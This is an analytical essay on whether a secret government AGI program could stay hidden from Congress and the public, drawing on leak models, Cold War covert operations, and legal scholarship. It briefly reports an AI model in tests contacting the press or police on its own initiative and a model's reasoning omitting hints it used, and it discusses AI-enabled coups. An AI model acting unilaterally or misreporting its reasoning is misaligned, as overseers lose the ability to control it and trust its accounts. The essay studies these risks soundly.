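How the law protects whistleblowers at an AI company depends on which agency their work is for. Since 2018 the law has barred reprisals against intelligence contractors' employees who tell an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees about lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a danger to public safety. They can appeal to a panel of inspectors general, but the law does not clearly let them sue. Employees on other Pentagon contracts can eventually sue their employer, under a separate law that excludes work for intelligence agencies. It is less clear whether either law covers employees of a company that tests or supplies a model without a contract.

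Since January 2026, California has protected some AI safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but a state law cannot authorize them to share classified information. The government can also revoke an employee's security clearance, which usually ends their job on the project, and courts rarely review such decisions.

None of these laws protects an employee who gives secrets to the press. The Espionage Act makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest, and in 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, another National Security Agency contractor, to more than five years in prison for sending one report to a news site. British law makes no such exception either. Katharine Gun, a translator at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegations. The Observer published the request more than two weeks before the invasion of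 Iraq, but the invasion went ahead. Prosecutors charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004.

Staff at AI companies have sometimes pressured their employers without breaking any law. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees could organize because news of the project had spread inside the company. On a classified contract, only the few employees with clearances would know what the work involved.

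### How long a secret lasts

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how secrets get out, mainly to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have come to light by now. The chance L that a secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t × φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and r is the chance that a given one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The model uses φ, the chance that at least one of them exposes it in a year, as the expected number of leaks per year. Grimes estimated r from three secrets that insiders exposed, assuming that each had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did.

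| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated r, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance that Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The first formula holds only if N stays constant. For groups that grow or shrink, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced t × φ with the integral of φ over time. The original version allowed the chance of exposure to fall as conspirators died, which is impossible for a cumulative probability.

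If 100,000 people share a secret for four years, the lowest leak rate gives an expected 0.336 leaks a year, or 1.34 in total. The chance of exposure is then 1 − e^(−1.34), or 74 percent. A 500-person project is much less likely to be exposed.

| People who know | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 74% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.8% | 37% |

In the earlier example of deterrence, the president held back only if the chance of exposure before the vote was above one-third. The small project's chance of exposure is that high only at the highest rate, and only if the misuse begins right after an election.

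The results depend heavily on r, which varies 60-fold across just three cases. Using the lowest rate, Grimes calculates that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent risk of exposure. The limit would be about 42 people at the highest rate. The time unit also matters, because φ cannot exceed one expected leak per year however many people know. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses a weekly rate instead, which would raise the 74 percent to about 80 percent.

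*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) raises more basic objections. All three secrets came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the sample may make secrets look more likely to leak than they are. The cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, while Snowden had to copy classified files and flee the country. Hagen is defending conspiracy theories against blanket dismissal, but the statistical points are sound whatever one thinks of those theories.

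His most relevant objection for a secret AGI program concerns partial knowledge. Grimes deliberately kept r low by counting the whole staff of the National Security Agency, though far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. If only 1,000 people knew, r would be 30 times higher, and the chance of exposing the 500-person project over four years would rise from 0.8 to 21 percent. But counting the whole staff when applying the model to a large program can overstate the chance of exposure. If a project employs 100,000 people but only 500 know what officials use its systems for, the chance of exposing the misuse depends mostly on those 500.

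For the Manhattan Project, with 120,000 people over three years, the model gives a 69 percent chance of exposure even at the lowest rate. But the American public learned about the bomb only after Hiroshima, partly because most workers did not know what they were making and wartime censors kept hints out of the newspapers. Soviet spies inside the project passed its secrets to Moscow, so a secret can leak without reaching voters.

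Hagen also points out that a secret may need to last only until it has served its purpose, which could be a single day for an irreversible act.

### When covert operations came out

O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) covers more cases than Grimes. It identifies 64 covert American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, most of which did not stay covert. In more than 70 percent of them, someone publicly accused the United States of meddling at the time.

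An accusation is much weaker than proof, especially when it comes from a hostile government and the US government denies it. Her figure also does not show what American voters knew when they voted. The timing varied widely in four well-known cases, which may not be typical.

| Target and dates, from O'Rourke | First substantial American press reports | Presidential elections in between |
|---|---|---|
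| Japan, 1952–68 | 1994 | Ten, from 1956 to 1992 |
| Cuba, 1960–61 | Around January 1961 | 1960 |
| Chile, 1962–73 | Late 1974 | 1964, 1968 and 1972 |
| Angola, 1975–76 | Late 1975 | None |

In the 1960 campaign, John F. Kennedy called for helping Fidel Castro's opponents. His rival, Vice President Richard Nixon, knew that the CIA was already training Cuban exiles, but he attacked the idea as reckless and later wrote that he had done so to protect the secret. Voters therefore didn't know that the policy the candidates were debating was already under way. President Eisenhower broke off relations with Cuba in January 1961, and Joseph and Malis note that The New York Times began speculating about a CIA invasion force shortly afterward.

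The most relevant precedent for domestic misuse of AGI is Operation CHAOS, in which the CIA spied on American antiwar protesters. Seymour Hersh's articles in The New York Times revealed both this program and the Chile operation, and on SpyCast (2022) the intelligence scholar Loch Johnson recalls the "firestorm" that followed in Washington. The spying began in 1967, and two presidential elections passed before Hersh reported it in December 1974. By then, Nixon had already resigned over Watergate.

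Early exposure does not guarantee punishment either. Newspapers reported on Reagan's support for the contras in 1982, and voters re-elected him two years later.

O'Rourke's figures may also overstate how often secrets come out, because she could count only operations that have left some public trace. Her list has 45 more covert attempts than the fullest earlier academic study, which suggests that scholars had missed many of them for decades. Differences in definition may explain some of the gap. *Four Cold War Covert Actions to be Disclosed* (Aftergood, 2016) reports that the CIA agreed only in 2015 to acknowledge four more Cold War operations, and that in 2016 it still would not say what they were.

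Foreign rivals often find out about secret programs first. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars*, which Preble (2019) reviews in *Covert Wars, To What End?*, shows that rival powers sometimes help hide each other's operations to stop a war from spreading. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and Washington kept quiet about it too. China might likewise learn about an American AGI program and have its own reasons not to tell anyone.

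### Fewer people to talk

AGI could greatly reduce the number of insiders who might object to a secret program or leak information about it, because AI systems could do most of the research and analysis. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2025 that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, partly because it would concentrate power in a small group that outsiders could not check.

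Suppose the 500-person project halves its staff every year, ending with about 31 people after four years, and only current staff can expose it. Under Grimes's corrected formula, the chance of exposure over those four years is 15 percent at the highest leak rate, compared with 37 percent if the staff stayed at 500. At the lowest rate, it is 0.3 percent, compared with 0.8 percent.

That calculation understates the risk of a leak, because people who leave still remember what they saw, and some will resent losing their jobs. Grimes warned that removing conspirators quickly could cause panic and disunity among the rest. A program that starts small and uses AI for each new task avoids this problem, since the people who might have objected never join it.

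AI systems might also refuse to help with misconduct, or even report it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, in scenarios that gave the model access to email and told it to act boldly, it sometimes tried to contact the press or law enforcement about serious wrongdoing by its users. But AI is a poor substitute for a human witness, because it could misread a situation, and a government could train the behavior out or run the system on a network with no outside connection. Officials could also use AI to watch the remaining staff for signs that someone was about to leak.

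However, each remaining insider could reveal more. Work done by AI can leave detailed logs of what officials asked for and what the system did, and one person could copy years of them. These logs would be more convincing than one employee's memory of a meeting. Hagen notes that confessions alone rarely turn a suspicion into an accepted fact, and an official accused on one person's word could deny it.

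### What outsiders can see

Building frontier AI leaves physical traces that are hard to hide. The largest AI data centers draw a gigawatt or more, roughly what 800,000 American homes use on average. They need power lines, cooling equipment and hundreds of thousands of chips from a few suppliers. The research group Epoch AI tracks such sites using satellite images and building permits. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a superintelligence project could stay hidden, and they expect it to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI.

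Secret government work would be much harder to tell apart from a company's own work if it were done in the company's commercial data center. Using a finished model also takes far less equipment than developing one. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, a cluster of 10,000 would draw 15 megawatts, compared with the 65 megawatts reportedly available at the National Security Agency's data center in Utah.

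Missing information can also suggest that a secret program exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If leading AI researchers disappeared from conferences and company websites, outsiders could draw a similar conclusion. But Flyorov could not tell from the missing articles how far the Americans had got or what they would do with a bomb.

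Using AGI would leave fewer traces than building it. Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, argue that communications technology makes covert missions more likely to be exposed, and leaders therefore less willing to attempt them. But while a bystander with a phone can film soldiers or a crashed plane, nobody can film an AI system reading a political opponent's messages, and the opponent may never find out that it happened.

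Americans knew about the National Security Agency's data center in Utah before they learned that the agency was collecting their phone records. In 2012 Wired put the unfinished building on its cover and reported a former agency official's warnings that the agency was spying on Americans. The agency denied this, and the order for the phone records became public only when Edward Snowden leaked it the following year.

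## What the record of covert operations shows about Congress

Members of Congress can leak secrets, so a president considering a covert operation has to allow for that. Two studies use Cold War data to test whether presidents began fewer covert operations when Congress was hostile or paying attention. They are the best available evidence that a legislature can restrain conduct most of its members cannot see.

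### Opposition and secrecy

A hostile Congress might be expected to make presidents more secretive. Under divided government, when the other party controls Congress, a president who wants to use force abroad faces critical hearings, speeches and fights over funding. A covert operation avoids most of this because few members know about it. If presidents reason this way, divided government should lead to fewer open military actions and more secret ones. Stronger opposition in Congress might likewise drive an AGI program further into secrecy.

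Smith (2019), in *Secret but Constrained*, tested this prediction on covert operations that the CIA began during the Cold War. He found that presidents were significantly less likely to begin a covert operation under divided government, the opposite of what was predicted. He also found no evidence that presidents used covert operations and open military force as substitutes for each other.

The difference between divided and unified government seems to have shrunk, and perhaps disappeared, after Congress reformed its oversight of intelligence in 1974 and 1975. Smith suggests that the reforms gave the minority party more of the information that the majority already had. Before the reforms, the CIA answered mainly to a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees. The majority party chaired those committees, so a president whose party controlled Congress dealt mostly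 with allies. After the reforms, presidents had to expect informed opponents whichever party controlled Congress.

### The threat to leak

Opponents in Congress can refuse money for an operation or investigate it after it fails, but both usually take many votes, while a single member can reveal it. The threat alone may be enough to stop it, since a covert operation loses much of its value once people know about it. Joe Biden, a former member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in 1986 that he had twice threatened to go public with Reagan administration plans he considered foolish. Senator Rockefeller made no such threat in his sealed letter about the warrantless wiretapping, and that program continued.

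Presidents can respond by telling fewer people. In 1966 Lyndon Johnson rejected a compromise that would have let more senators hear about the CIA's work, because he did not trust William Fulbright, the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, to keep the agency's secrets. Fulbright was a fellow Democrat, and Nedal and Schramm find that presidents often worried more about critics in their own party than about the opposition.

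The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of December 1974 made it harder to hide covert operations from Congress. It required the president to find that each operation was important to national security and to report it to six committees "in a timely fashion". The next month the Senate set up the Church Committee, chaired by Frank Church, to investigate abuses by the intelligence agencies. It had 11 members and 150 staff and worked for 16 months, according to the Senate's *Church Committee Created*. The National Security Archive's *Church Committee Faced White House Attempts to Curb CIA Probe* describes how the White House and the CIA tried to restrict the committee's access to evidence. At the agencies' request, the committee removed three chapters from its final report, along with two sections of the chapter on covert action.

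The investigation led the Senate to create a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1980, Congress loosened the rules by cutting the number of committees that had to be told about covert action from eight to two and letting presidents tell only the Gang of Eight in the most sensitive cases. New covert operations surged under Reagan, although the committees still existed.

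### Measuring attention through speeches

Nedal and Schramm think these ups and downs depend less on formal rules or party control than on congressional attention, meaning how much legislators talk publicly about intelligence. They collected about 1.8 million House and Senate floor speeches from between 1945 and 1991. To find speeches about overseeing the agencies, they searched for terms such as "CIA" and "intelligence activities", then used a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. They measured attention each year as the share of all speeches that were on this subject. They preferred speeches to hearings because committees can meet in secret and a majority can block hearings that would embarrass its president.

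They compared this measure with known covert American attempts to change foreign governments from 1947 to 1989. With other factors held constant, the estimated chance of a new attempt was less than one-third as high when attention was at its 90th percentile as when it was at its 10th.

The true effect could be much smaller or larger than that. The attention coefficient in this model has a t statistic of −1.91, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is about 1.96 in either direction. Nedal and Schramm report that the difference between the two predicted chances is significant. Still, a rough calculation from the coefficient gives a 95 percent range from about one-tenth as likely to just as likely. Simpler versions of the model give clearer results, but averaging attention over two years weakens the effect.

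A common cause could also explain the pattern. After Vietnam, Congress became more suspicious of the executive just as relations with the Soviet Union improved and presidents may have wanted fewer covert operations. The statistics cannot fully separate these explanations, but records of what officials told one another are more helpful. In 1973, for example, while a Senate subcommittee was investigating American interference in Chile, the assistant secretary of state for the region warned that exposure would do far more damage than in the past. The administration kept paying opponents of President Salvador Allende but avoided making more explicit commitments to coup plotters. The Chilean military still overthrew him that September.

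Voters did not appear to be driving Congress. In a national poll in December 1974, during a CIA scandal, 39 percent of Americans wanted to cut back secret political operations, about 35 percent wanted to keep or expand them, and 26 percent were unsure. Legislators' attention often rose before public scandals and outlasted them. The prospect of facing voters had no clear effect on presidents either. Presidential election years were weakly associated with fewer new attempts, but chance could easily explain this. A president worried about an election could also have held back the year before, which could hide an effect.

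### Why the studies disagree

Nedal and Schramm find no clear effect of divided government. They count only attempts to change governments, while Smith counts CIA operations more broadly. They also report that duplicate entries in his data distorted the calculation of how long each country had gone without an operation. When they corrected the errors and reran his code, divided government was no longer statistically significant in the main models.

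That does not show that party control has no effect. In their full model, divided government still goes with about 37 percent lower odds of a new attempt, though chance could easily explain the difference. Their main models also adjust for which president was in office, which leaves little to compare. Kennedy, Johnson and Carter always had their own party in control of Congress and Nixon and Ford never did, so the estimate depends mostly on Truman, Eisenhower and Reagan. Without that adjustment, the t statistic for divided government is −1.87, almost the same as that for the main attention result.

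Eisenhower's presidency is the best evidence against relying on an opposition-controlled Congress to check a president. He faced a Democratic Congress for six of his eight years and still authorized more covert regime-change operations than any other Cold War president. Democrats had the power to watch him more closely but didn't want to use it. In 1956 the Senate, where they held a narrow majority, voted 59–27 against creating a joint committee to oversee the CIA.

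Both studies therefore suggest that Congress exerts some restraint, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much. The case for attention is somewhat stronger because officials' own records support it, especially those about Angola.

### Angola, 1975–76

In 1975 Portugal was about to give up its colony of Angola, and three armed movements were fighting to control it. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed one of them, the MPLA. President Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, wanted to help its two rivals, the FNLA and UNITA.

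Robb (2024), in *The Limits of Covert Action in an Election Year*, argues that Ford chose secret aid over open intervention largely because he feared the public reaction as the 1976 election approached. To that extent, domestic opposition pushed a president toward secrecy. The timing is also a problem for Nedal and Schramm's argument, because the operation began in the year that congressional attention peaked. They reply that this attention did not prevent the operation but did limit its size and methods.

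The minutes of White House meetings support them. In June 1975 William Colby, the director of the CIA, warned that the operation would attract a lot of criticism. Ford answered that they could not "sit here and worry about six Committees", and Colby replied that he worried about "leakage and scandal". Ford approved the program in July, with an initial $6 million. Colby wanted to send money instead of weapons because this would "keep Congress off our backs". The CIA could not itself operate inside Angola, so it worked through neighboring Zaire and relied on mercenaries. In September Kissinger complained that in 1960 the United States would have won. Colby agreed and said that now "we have to tip-toe through the tulips with Congress".

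Colby briefed the committees, as the Hughes-Ryan Amendment required, but implied that the operation would end soon. In the September minutes, Kissinger says that Congress has been informed, and Colby replies that it was told confidentially, though Robb writes that the administration kept the program from the Senate's intelligence overseers. The program grew for months after the briefings began.

Robert David Johnson's *Clark Amendment article* recounts the series of accidents that made the Angola operation vulnerable. Dick Clark, a first-term senator from Iowa, had recently become chair of the subcommittee on Africa, a post few senators wanted. One colleague he invited to his hearings asked where Angola was. On a trip to southern Africa, Clark got detailed information from CIA officials who feared that the operation would become public anyway. The New York Times exposed the scale of foreign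 involvement in September.

In November the program ran out of money. A CIA official told the Foreign Relations Committee that American aid had reached $32 million. Edward Mulcahy of the State Department arrived late and, unaware of this testimony, told the committee that American involvement had not changed since 1974. The committee then unanimously approved Clark's proposal to ban covert aid. Johnson's account suggests that most members were angrier about the false testimony than about the policy.

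John Tunney, a Democratic senator from California, found a faster method. He attached a ban to the annual military spending bill, which Ford would find hard to veto. Tunney had admitted that he knew "little or nothing" about the region, but he was up for re-election and wanted the support of antiwar Democrats. The next election did affect the secret program in this case, because it gave Tunney a reason to attack it.

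Kissinger spent four hours lobbying nearly two dozen senators against the ban, but the Senate approved it on December 19 by 54 votes to 22. The House agreed on January 27, 1976, by 323 to 99. More than two-thirds of those voting in each chamber supported it, so a veto would probably have failed. Time reported that Ford called the Senate's vote "a deep tragedy for all countries whose security depends on the United States", but he signed the bill on February 9.

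The administration obeyed. Bush (1976) told a House subcommittee in *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence* that the CIA had canceled arms flights, the recruitment of foreign fighters and orders for military equipment. The agency kept about $3.85 million to wind the program down, mainly by helping the two movements with food, shelter and resettlement. But Ford had approved a total of $31.7 million, and the CIA had released the last installment nine days before the Senate voted, by which time the MPLA had already declared itself the government of Angola.

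Clark's amendment extended the ban that June. Officials in the Carter administration were unsure what it still allowed (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). In 1977 the CIA director worried that the earlier Tunney ban might even rule out secret propaganda. When the administration sounded out members of Congress about helping UNITA, someone leaked the discussions, and officials publicly denied that they wanted a new program. The administration instead encouraged other countries, including South Africa and Saudi Arabia, to support UNITA.

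Congress repealed the Clark Amendment in 1985, with 34 senators opposed. The Reagan administration soon briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee on a plan to send UNITA $15 million in covert aid, according to The Intercept (2021). In 1986 the House voted 229–186 to allow such aid without an open debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*. Clark and Tunney had both lost their seats at the first elections they faced after the ban, so other legislators had little electoral incentive to follow their example.

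### What carries over to AGI

The Angola operation depended on weapons, aircraft, foreign governments, mercenaries and repeated requests for money. Each of these gave Congress or the press a chance to discover it. Building a large government AI system would create similar chances of discovery, but officials using an existing system might need none of these things.

Both studies also cover only operations that have become known. If presidents hid their operations better when Congress was hostile, the data would show a fall in covert action that never happened. Hostile legislators might also have exposed operations that a friendly Congress would have left hidden, which would bias the data in the opposite direction, and nobody can tell which effect was larger.

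All the operations took place abroad, and the latest began in 1989. Congress still had many liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats then, and members of both parties voted for the Angola ban. Nedal and Schramm expect partisanship to matter more today. If so, Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 could make more difference than their Cold War results imply. Smith's results are evidence against this, since divided government made less difference, or none, after the reforms.

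Congressional attention can also push a president to expand a covert operation. In the 1980s Charlie Wilson, a Democratic congressman from Texas, used his seat on the defense appropriations subcommittee to steer extra money to the secret war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Both chambers passed a resolution in 1984 calling for effective support for the Afghan rebels. Nedal and Schramm argue that publicity still made the operation harder to run. But legislators who fear that China will build AGI first might press for a larger secret program, as Wilson did with the Afghan war.

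Legislators also need public revelations to talk about. Congress paid more attention to the CIA in 1967, when Ramparts magazine revealed that the agency had secretly funded an American student organization, and much more after the press exposed Operation CHAOS, the agency's spying on antiwar protesters. These stories about abuses at home drew attention to operations abroad that Congress might otherwise have ignored. Misuse of AGI against Americans would probably produce a similar reaction, but only after somebody exposed it. Speeches about chatbots or data centers would not necessarily make officials worry about a classified program.

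The most serious gap is that both studies measure only whether an operation began. To start one, officials had to make a plan, find money and get the president's approval, and at each step they might consider how Congress would react. A finished AGI system would be available every day, and officials could direct it at a new target with a single instruction. Neither study shows whether Congress restrains the use of a capability the government already has. Operation CHAOS is a discouraging example because it continued for years while congressional attention to intelligence was rising.

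The findings better support the idea that Congress can influence a program while officials are still deciding its size and what it may do. Colby was already limiting the Angola operation months before the Senate voted, because he expected trouble from Congress. Similar caution could affect an AGI program even if its opponents lack the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Nedal and Schramm measured attention to intelligence oversight in general, and most members did not know about the operations that this attention seems to have discouraged. Regular public debate about how the government uses AI could therefore discourage some secret projects that Congress has never heard of, if the officials planning them believe they might one day have to explain themselves.

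## Why a secret AI program is harder to oversee than earlier secrets

When senators learned about the Angola operation, they had no trouble understanding it, because they already knew what rifles and mercenaries were used for. But a committee could obtain every document about a secret AI system and still not know why the system acted as it did, and the officials who used it might not know either.

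Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former legal adviser at the National Security Council, calls this problem the "double black box". The outer box is official secrecy. The inner box is the AI system itself, because even its designers usually cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), an interview about her book of the same name, Deeks says she wrote the book assuming that AGI was not imminent. She expects AGI to make the problem worse. The public might learn that a government had such a system but would probably not know exactly what it could do.

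### Three questions about one cyber operation

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that defends American computer networks. At 3:47 a.m., a foreign military's AI probes the controls of the East Coast's power grid. Within 30 milliseconds, the American system calculates a 99.7 percent chance that this is reconnaissance for a future attack. In less than a second, it chooses a counterattack allowed by standing orders. Three minutes after the probe, it has knocked out foreign air defenses. An officer hears about it at 3:51, the president hears at 7:30, and congressional leaders find out later that day from CNN.

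A cautious military would have the AI system recommend a cyberattack and an officer approve it. Congress would probably still hear about it afterward, since the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* require the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 48 hours after such an operation. A committee that asked why the system recommended the attack would need to establish whether the attack was legal and sensible, and who was responsible for it. Deeks argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that secrecy already makes such questions hard to answer and that AI makes them harder.

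To judge whether a use of secret AI was legal, the committee needs to know how the government interprets the law, and that interpretation may also be secret. Guariglia (2026), testifying to Congress for the digital rights group EFF, warned in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* about adding AI to surveillance that already depends on "mostly classified legal interpretations". The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for cyber weapons* entitle the committees to combined results of the Pentagon's legal reviews every quarter, but those reviews cover the weapon rather than the decision to use it, which is what the committee is asking about.

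Even with the legal advice, the committee would still have to find out how the system applied it. Deeks describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay and her colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that detected speeding from real driving data. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, partly because the programmers had to decide details such as whether three seconds over the limit counted. The law of war is much vaguer than a speed limit. It requires commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and a modern AI system may have no identifiable step where it does this.

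The committee may struggle to judge whether the decision to attack was sensible, because the evidence about the foreign probe may come from intelligence sources that officials do not want to reveal. The 99.7 percent figure helps only a little, since it concerns the purpose of the probe and not whether attacking was wise. The committee could ask for the system's own explanation, but Deeks warns that AI systems can produce plausible explanations that are made up. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model would mention in its written reasoning that it had used hints researchers put in its questions. When the model used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

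Secrecy can hide who approved an operation, and AI adds more people who could be responsible, including the commander who wrote the standing orders, the officer who accepted the AI's recommendation, and the company that trained the model. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) notes that even government lawyers will struggle to trace the training data, especially when contractors do the training.

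Rozenshtein pointed out to Deeks that human officials also give false reasons for their decisions, sometimes without realizing it. She replied that Congress can keep questioning a cabinet secretary whose answers seem unreasonable, and that this might be harder with an AI system. Her reply is persuasive when a system makes a bad decision on its own, but less so when officials deliberately misuse it. If a president's aide asks an AI system for ways to pressure a senator, the request itself is damning, however the system produced its answer. The main obstacle to oversight is then ordinary secrecy, which hides the request from Congress.

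Patel points out that legislators may not know which incidents to investigate, because they may not know how much autonomy a weapon had or whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report. The notice laws are also written for separate events, whereas an AI system that supports commanders may run around the clock. Deeks had already raised a similar problem in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (2020), arguing that smaller and less visible operations leave legislatures trying to hold the executive to account after the fact.

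### CORONA and MKULTRA

Managers inside a secret program sometimes prefer not to understand it. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) use a mathematical model to explain why secretive agencies have produced both great inventions and shameful failures. In the model, a researcher has a risky idea and a manager decides whether to develop it. Both the initial trial and the finished product cause political damage. Whoever authorizes a step suffers all the damage from it, while the other person suffers only part.

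Suppose, for example, that a trial has a 20 percent chance of success, and success is worth 100 to both people. Authorizing the trial costs 15, and authorizing the product costs 40. The person who did not authorize a step bears a fifth of its cost.

| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The manager openly approves the trial | 0.2 × (100 − 40) − 15 = −3 for the manager |
| The researcher runs the trial in secret | 0.2 × (100 − 8) − 15 = 3.4 for the researcher |
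| The manager suspects a secret trial but does not ask | 0.2 × (100 − 40) − 3 = 9 for the manager |
| The manager asks, learns the details and stops the trial | 0 for the manager |

The manager would refuse an open request, but the researcher gains by going ahead secretly. The manager then does best by not asking, even if asking is free and would reveal everything. Both have the same goals and costs in this example, so the secrecy does not come from disagreement.

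Joseph and Poznansky extend this reasoning to Congress. Congress also wants the inventions, and sharing secrets more widely gives foreign spies more chances to steal them, so it may tolerate rules that let managers stay ignorant. Legislators who want to beat China to AGI would have both reasons to tolerate such rules.

CORONA, the first American spy satellite program, grew out of an Air Force project that was classified but reported to Congress. Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles was under pressure to cut spending, and many experts doubted that satellites would work. He forbade even mock-ups without his approval and refused to start serious development. Air Force officers then planned to announce that the project was over and secretly restart it at the CIA, whose director could spend money without receipts. President Eisenhower apparently approved the plan in a note on the back of an envelope.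 Its first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy-plane flights combined.

MKULTRA, the CIA's search for methods of mind control, began in April 1953. Director Allen Dulles set aside $300,000 free of normal financial controls and let a chemist, Sidney Gottlieb, run experiments as he saw fit. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge, including men lured by sex workers to a CIA apartment in San Francisco. That November an Army employee, Frank Olson, fell to his death from a hotel window shortly after the team secretly drugged him. Dulles criticized Gottlieb's judgment in a letter but did not formally reprimand him, and the CIA did not widen its inquiry to the rest of the program. Gottlieb eventually concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful.

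Secrecy helped both CORONA and MKULTRA avoid a refusal, so it does not explain why CORONA succeeded and MKULTRA became abusive. In Joseph and Poznansky's account, the main political risk of CORONA was that it would look like a waste of money, while MKULTRA required experiments on people who had not agreed to them. CORONA also had a clearer test of success, which was whether a satellite returned usable photographs. MKULTRA's researchers could experiment for years without a comparable result.

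Overseers could see little of either program once the CIA was in charge. The agency did not ask Congress or the White House to approve MKULTRA's most controversial experiments. A legislator who saw only the dollar amounts could not have distinguished the program that photographed missile sites from the one that drugged strangers. In 1973 Gottlieb destroyed MKULTRA's files on the orders of CIA director Richard Helms. Some financial records survived because another office had stored them, and the CIA found them in 1977 while answering a freedom-of-information request.

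The evidence that secrecy made CORONA possible is weaker than it looks, because an open Air Force program might also have won approval after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Eisenhower approved CORONA a few months after the launch. Joseph and Poznansky acknowledge that Sputnik changed officials' views and treat the period after it as a separate case.

A secret AGI program could do both kinds of work with the same system. One team might use it to design better satellites while another tested persuasive messages on thousands of Americans online. Like MKULTRA, the second project would experiment on people without their consent, but it would need no drugs or apartment, and the victims might never notice.

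### Fewer officials who can refuse or testify

Congress has often depended on officials who disagreed with their superiors or worried about what they were doing. CIA officials gave Senator Clark details of the Angola operation, and Justice Department leaders threatened to resign over the warrantless wiretapping. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer who has since joined Anthropic, argues that AI could remove much of this independence.

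Rozenshtein's lecture starts from the theory of the "unitary executive", which holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that the president must therefore be able to control everyone who uses it. In practice, no president can supervise nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and "nothing will happen". Rozenshtein thinks AI could solve this problem in four steps.

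1. The White House trains a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, so that it predicts what the president would want.
2. Officials have to clear their memos and decisions with the model, including on subjects the president has never considered.
3. The president reviews a sample of the model's decisions and corrects it.
4. Other AI tools read employees' messages for signs of disagreement or disloyalty.

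Rozenshtein calls the result the "unitary artificial executive". He says the government has already tried something like the last step. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used an AI model from Meta to sort employees' replies to an offer of paid resignation. He later said he did not know how far the office had got with such efforts.

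Such a system would also weaken congressional oversight. Officials who no longer make decisions cannot explain them to a committee, and others may be afraid to object in writing if software reads everything they write. If AI replaces some officials, fewer people could leak.

Jack Goldsmith, whose account of legal checks on the presidency depends heavily on such officials, is skeptical. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 conversation with Rozenshtein, he doubted that the government could build this within three to five years and asked how a model could learn preferences that keep changing. After American forces struck a suspected drug boat twice in September 2025, Trump said he would not have wanted the second strike. Goldsmith was unsure that a model trained on Trump's preferences would have made a better decision than the officials in charge. He also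 thought presidents would lose the facts and arguments that come out when agencies debate a decision.

Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that total control is unlikely so soon. He argued instead that AI only has to follow the president's wishes more closely than current officials do. Even a 10 percent increase in presidential power would matter, he said, because the presidency is already too strong compared with Congress. This narrower claim is much easier to believe, particularly for routine decisions such as asylum applications.

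Goldsmith's hardest question was why tighter control by an elected president would be bad if the AI obeyed the law. Rozenshtein replied that nobody knows how to guarantee that it would, and that people who like the idea should imagine their opponents in office. But Goldsmith has a point about accountability. If officials could not distort or ignore orders, voters would know whom to blame, and a president would find it harder to claim, as Reagan did over Iran-Contra, that subordinates had acted without his knowledge. That would help only after the misconduct became public, and independent officials are one of the main sources of such disclosures.

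### Officials with better AI than their overseers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what might happen if a few officials had exclusive access to AI that surpassed the best human experts at political strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could get this access without breaking any rules. A government might withhold dangerous abilities from the public and most of the program's staff, while a president demanded full use of them on national security grounds. The officials might also hide from Congress how capable the system was.

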